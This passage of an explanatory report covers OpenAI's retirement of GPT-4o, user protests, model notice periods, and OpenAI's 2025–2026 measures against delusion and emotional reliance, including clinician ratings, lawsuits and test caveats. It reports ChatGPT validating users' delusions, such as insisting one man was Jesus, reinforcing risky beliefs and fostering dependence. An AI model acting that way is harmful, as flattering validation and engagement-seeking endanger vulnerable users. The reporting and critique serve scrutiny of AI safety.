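OpenAI supported its decision by writing that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say which users it was counting. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied the figure to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. If OpenAI meant a share of all weekly users, the number would be closer to 700,000.

The percentage is also low partly because most users could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored it only for paid plans, which included Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. If one user in twenty had such a plan, OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o, which is still a small minority. A daily figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week.

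The share among subscribers could mislead in the other direction, because people who badly wanted GPT-4o had a reason to start paying. Without the number of subscribers and a weekly count, outsiders can't tell how popular the model still was. Even so, OpenAI is probably right that most people who could have picked GPT-4o had moved on, or at least accepted the newer default. The figure doesn't show how much the remaining users depended on GPT-4o. But even on the lower estimate, far more people chose it on a single day than posted under #keep4o in eight months, which suggests that the campaign was only the visible part of a larger group.

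### Protest and home-made copies

According to Wu, posts under the hashtag rose quickly after the announcement and peaked around 13 February at a higher level than in August. When Altman appeared on the podcast TBPN a week before the removal, a host reported "thousands of messages" about GPT-4o in the live chat. Altman said relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" and "no longer an abstract concept", but he did not discuss the retirement directly.

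Some users tried to build their own replacement by connecting to GPT-4o through the API and using the original model to train the copy. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help some isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, and that the most attached users might grieve as they would the loss of a friend.

The API was a less reliable way to keep GPT-4o than it seemed. OpenAI wrote on 29 January that nothing was changing there "at this time". But VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI had already given developers about three months' notice that it would remove the chat version of GPT-4o on 16 February. This version had followed the updates OpenAI made to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Wu found that in August 2026 the newest fixed version still available dated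 from November 2024. Anyone who rebuilt their companion on it got an earlier GPT-4o than the one they had lost.

This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

### Notice periods since February 2026

OpenAI gave more warning of later retirements than it had for GPT-4o, though the length varied. On 28 May 2026 it gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. Both had limited usage, and only paying users could select them. In September it gave four weeks' notice for GPT-5.5 on all plans, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (凤凰网, 2026).

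| Model | Announcement | Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-4o, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 28 days |

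OpenAI did not explain why o3 got three times as long as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives developers firmer terms, with at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, including the chat versions. OpenAI may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice, and it reserves the right to act sooner for safety or legal reasons. It does not appear to have set a comparable minimum for ChatGPT users, who still depend on the general promise of "plenty of advance notice".

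OpenAI also now retires ChatGPT models much sooner than it used to. GPT-4o lasted 641 days from its release to its second removal, whereas GPT-5.1 lasted about four months and GPT-5.5 less than six. Users may have less time to get attached to each model, but they have to adjust more often. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, which was less than seven months old. Its fans complained that the replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior, and the headline of Blake's (2026) report, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, included the words "this is painful".

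## What did OpenAI do about delusion and emotional reliance?

Retiring GPT-4o could not remove the risks Altman described in August 2025, because people confide in ChatGPT's other models too. OpenAI also set out to change how ChatGPT responds to distress, and explained its first plans 16 days after his post.

### Long conversations and safety routing

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges. In long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", so ChatGPT might respond well to the first sign of a crisis but badly many messages later. This is a serious weakness because delusions can develop over very long conversations, like the 300-hour one that the New York Times analysed.

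OpenAI also described a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play, respond with curiosity and so reinforce the belief. OpenAI was working on an update that would make GPT-5 explain the danger and recommend rest. The example supports PC Gamer's objection that ChatGPT may fail to recognise users who are losing touch with reality.

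On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT's router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI later called this safety routing. It had found in tests that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

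Users who had chosen GPT-4o protested when OpenAI began testing this later in the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (Willison, 2025). He also wrote that "sensitive and emotional topics" could trigger it, which is a much broader category than acute distress. Someone who told GPT-4o about a bad day might get an answer from a different model without realising it.

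OpenAI had a good reason to override a user's choice of model in a real crisis, since clinicians later judged GPT-4o's replies clearly worse than the newer model's. It had less reason to make users ask which model was answering, although a notice in the middle of a crisis might be upsetting.

### The October update

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, and on 27 October it published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating replies. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and used them to train the model and track its performance.

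OpenAI also changed the Model Spec to make some existing goals more explicit. Models should support users' real-world relationships, respond safely to possible signs of delusion or mania, and avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may be related to distress. In one sample conversation, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to the good things people give the user, not to replace those people. In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Newton noticed that the reply then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT easier or better, which invites the user to keep talking and to compliment it.

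OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were affected, along with several measures of the new model. The numbers of people below are based on a figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and delusion | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% (560,000 people), psychosis or mania only | 0.15% (1.2 million people) |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 42% |
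| Automated score, GPT-5 of 15 August | 27.3% | 50.7% |
| Automated score, GPT-5 of 3 October | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in live use since 15 August | 65% | About 80% |

The clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations, and OpenAI gave only the relative improvement. If the clinicians had objected to 50 of every 100 GPT-4o replies about emotional reliance, a 42% fall would still leave 29 objectionable replies per 100.

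The automated scores rose much more, but OpenAI says in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. If a teacher makes an exam from the questions one student got wrong, another student of the same ability will usually do better on it. This effect probably explains some of the rise, though outsiders can't tell how much. It would not explain the improvement in live use, but OpenAI judged those replies by its own guides too. Willison complained that the company gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contained.

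The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. A score of 97.6% means that the model followed OpenAI's guide very closely, but an individual clinician might still object to quite a few of its answers.

OpenAI compared the October model with the GPT-5 of 15 August. It announced GPT-5's warmer personality that same day, as Ha reported in *GPT-5 is supposed to be nicer now* (2025), so the baseline was almost certainly the warmer model. The October results include no scores for the cooler GPT-5 launched on 7 August, so they can't show whether the added warmth made the model worse at discouraging reliance. If it did, part of the October improvement only reversed that decline. OpenAI had not yet created its tests for emotional reliance when it released the warmer version, so it ran them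 on that version only afterwards. The clinicians' comparison used GPT-4o as the baseline instead, so it is the better evidence that ChatGPT had improved since the spring.

### Do better replies improve people's lives?

In his post, Altman judged reliance by its effect on people's lives over years, and on 4 August OpenAI had promised to improve how it measured "real-world usefulness over the long term". The October scores measure whether ChatGPT's replies followed OpenAI's guides, not how using it affected people over time.

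For delusion, the test measures something fairly close to the harm OpenAI wants to prevent, because a reply that confirms a dangerous belief can do damage straight away. But emotional reliance can build up over months. ChatGPT could pass the test every evening by encouraging Ben, the lonely man in the earlier example, to see other people, while he kept skipping his climbing club.

To apply Altman's test, OpenAI would have to follow a sample of users for a year or more and ask about their goals, their friendships and any attempts to use ChatGPT less. It could also give randomly chosen groups different versions of the model, as it already does in A/B tests, and see which group was doing better at the end.

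### How many people were at risk?

OpenAI's figure of 0.07% seems to support Altman's claim that only "a small percentage" of users cannot tell fiction from reality, and its figure of 0.15% is consistent with his estimate of "way under" 1% for unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. But both figures cover a single week, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improved.

Rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's system finds 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds about 300 people. The system would then flag about 700 users in a million, or 0.07%. More than two-fifths of those flags would be mistakes, and the system would still miss 100 real cases. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives to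 find enough of the real cases.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because ChatGPT's constant validation could be especially harmful to people prone to delusional thinking. Studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to it.

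These numbers can't be ranked because they count different things. The 50 cases are those reporters found, so the true number is probably higher, perhaps much higher. OpenAI's 560,000 people showed possible signs of illness in their messages, but many may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The 5% to 15% are people with a tendency, most of whom may never have a crisis. If ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, that would be 40 to 120 million people. This is a rough guide to how many might need protection, but it is little help in estimating how many ChatGPT has harmed.

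None of the three figures gives the number of people whose delusions ChatGPT caused or made worse. Estimating that would require comparing ChatGPT users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

### Treating adults like adults

On 14 October, nearly two weeks before OpenAI published its data, Altman said on X that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax most restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, Altman acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He also said that ChatGPT would soon be able to act like a friend for those who wanted one, and that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in December.

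Altman presented this as part of the principle of treating "adult users like adults", a phrase from his August post. After criticism, he added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (2025). In August he had been proud that OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar". Letting adults write erotica with a chatbot could raise similar problems of attachment, though it is not quite the same as offering such an avatar.

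Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, recalled in a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that a role-playing game built on the company's AI filled up with sexual content that year. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". OpenAI banned erotic uses, but Adler wrote that the intensity of users' emotional attachments had been a greater concern than the erotica.

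Adler wanted OpenAI to prove that it had reduced the risks and to report on them regularly, perhaps every quarter. He called the October figures a small step, but objected that they included no historical comparisons. OpenAI had good evidence that ChatGPT's replies had improved, but his objection holds for the number of people affected, because OpenAI had not shown that fewer users were in trouble.

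OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Altman had written that ChatGPT would act like a friend only if users wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing". That same month, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees quoted in the New York Times investigation. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This goal makes Altman's assurance harder to accept without evidence, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI relaxed its rules to gain users.

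On 12 November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. In OpenAI's own tests, the model did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August one, according to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Early measurements from live use also suggested that it did worse on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence, and slightly better on mental health. OpenAI released the model while it was still investigating, so some of October's progress on reliance may have lasted less than six weeks.

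OpenAI twice postponed the "adult mode" that would have allowed erotica, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. OpenAI's advisers had warned that sexually explicit chats could foster unhealthy attachments with serious consequences for mental health. Its age-estimation system was also wrong about 10% of the time, the models sometimes produced illegal sexual scenarios, and some investors saw too little profit to justify the risk.

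OpenAI now planned long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. This was close to what Adler had asked for, but Altman had already announced the feature. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and OpenAI's release notes for October do not mention it.

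### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They later also alleged that the company had shortened safety testing and weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

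Other cases are more directly about delusion. Michael Lines, who sued in July 2026, alleges that ChatGPT led him to believe first that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), the logs show that ChatGPT persisted even after Lines said he was worried about being delusional. If the logs are complete, they are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but a court would still have to decide whether Lines would have become ill without ChatGPT.

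The lawsuits have continued. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes one claiming that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on his treatment. On 16 October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

OpenAI has expressed sympathy to the Raine family. When a California man claimed that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions, the company said that its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). Altman replied more personally after Elon Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. "It is genuinely hard," he wrote, as quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*. He argued that OpenAI had to protect vulnerable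 users while keeping ChatGPT useful for everyone else, a conflict his August post had left unresolved.

### Safeguards and test results in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI returned to the problem of long conversations with *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It had trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation and introduced "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry those signs into later conversations. In difficult test cases involving suicide or self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones.

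These measures cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said it might next use similar methods in biology and cybersecurity, but did not mention delusion or emotional reliance. Reliance would be an obvious candidate because it shows up as a pattern over many conversations, although keeping notes on a user's emotional life would intrude more on privacy.

Results on emotional reliance have been uneven. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its new voice model, GPT-Live-1, scored 0.82 on difficult prompts, down from 0.88 for the previous voice mode. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation, and improved on emotional reliance in the tests for users under 18. OpenAI warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable, because the tests and grading change. The scores therefore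 cannot be used to trace progress since October 2025.

The Astra card also states that models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. OpenAI went further for teenagers when it launched a teen version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026 and barred it from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, took this as proof that OpenAI could also switch off harmful features for adults but chose not to. OpenAI could answer that adults may want a chatbot that plays a character, but that defence is weaker for users who come to believe the feelings are real.

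In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after it failed tests in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).
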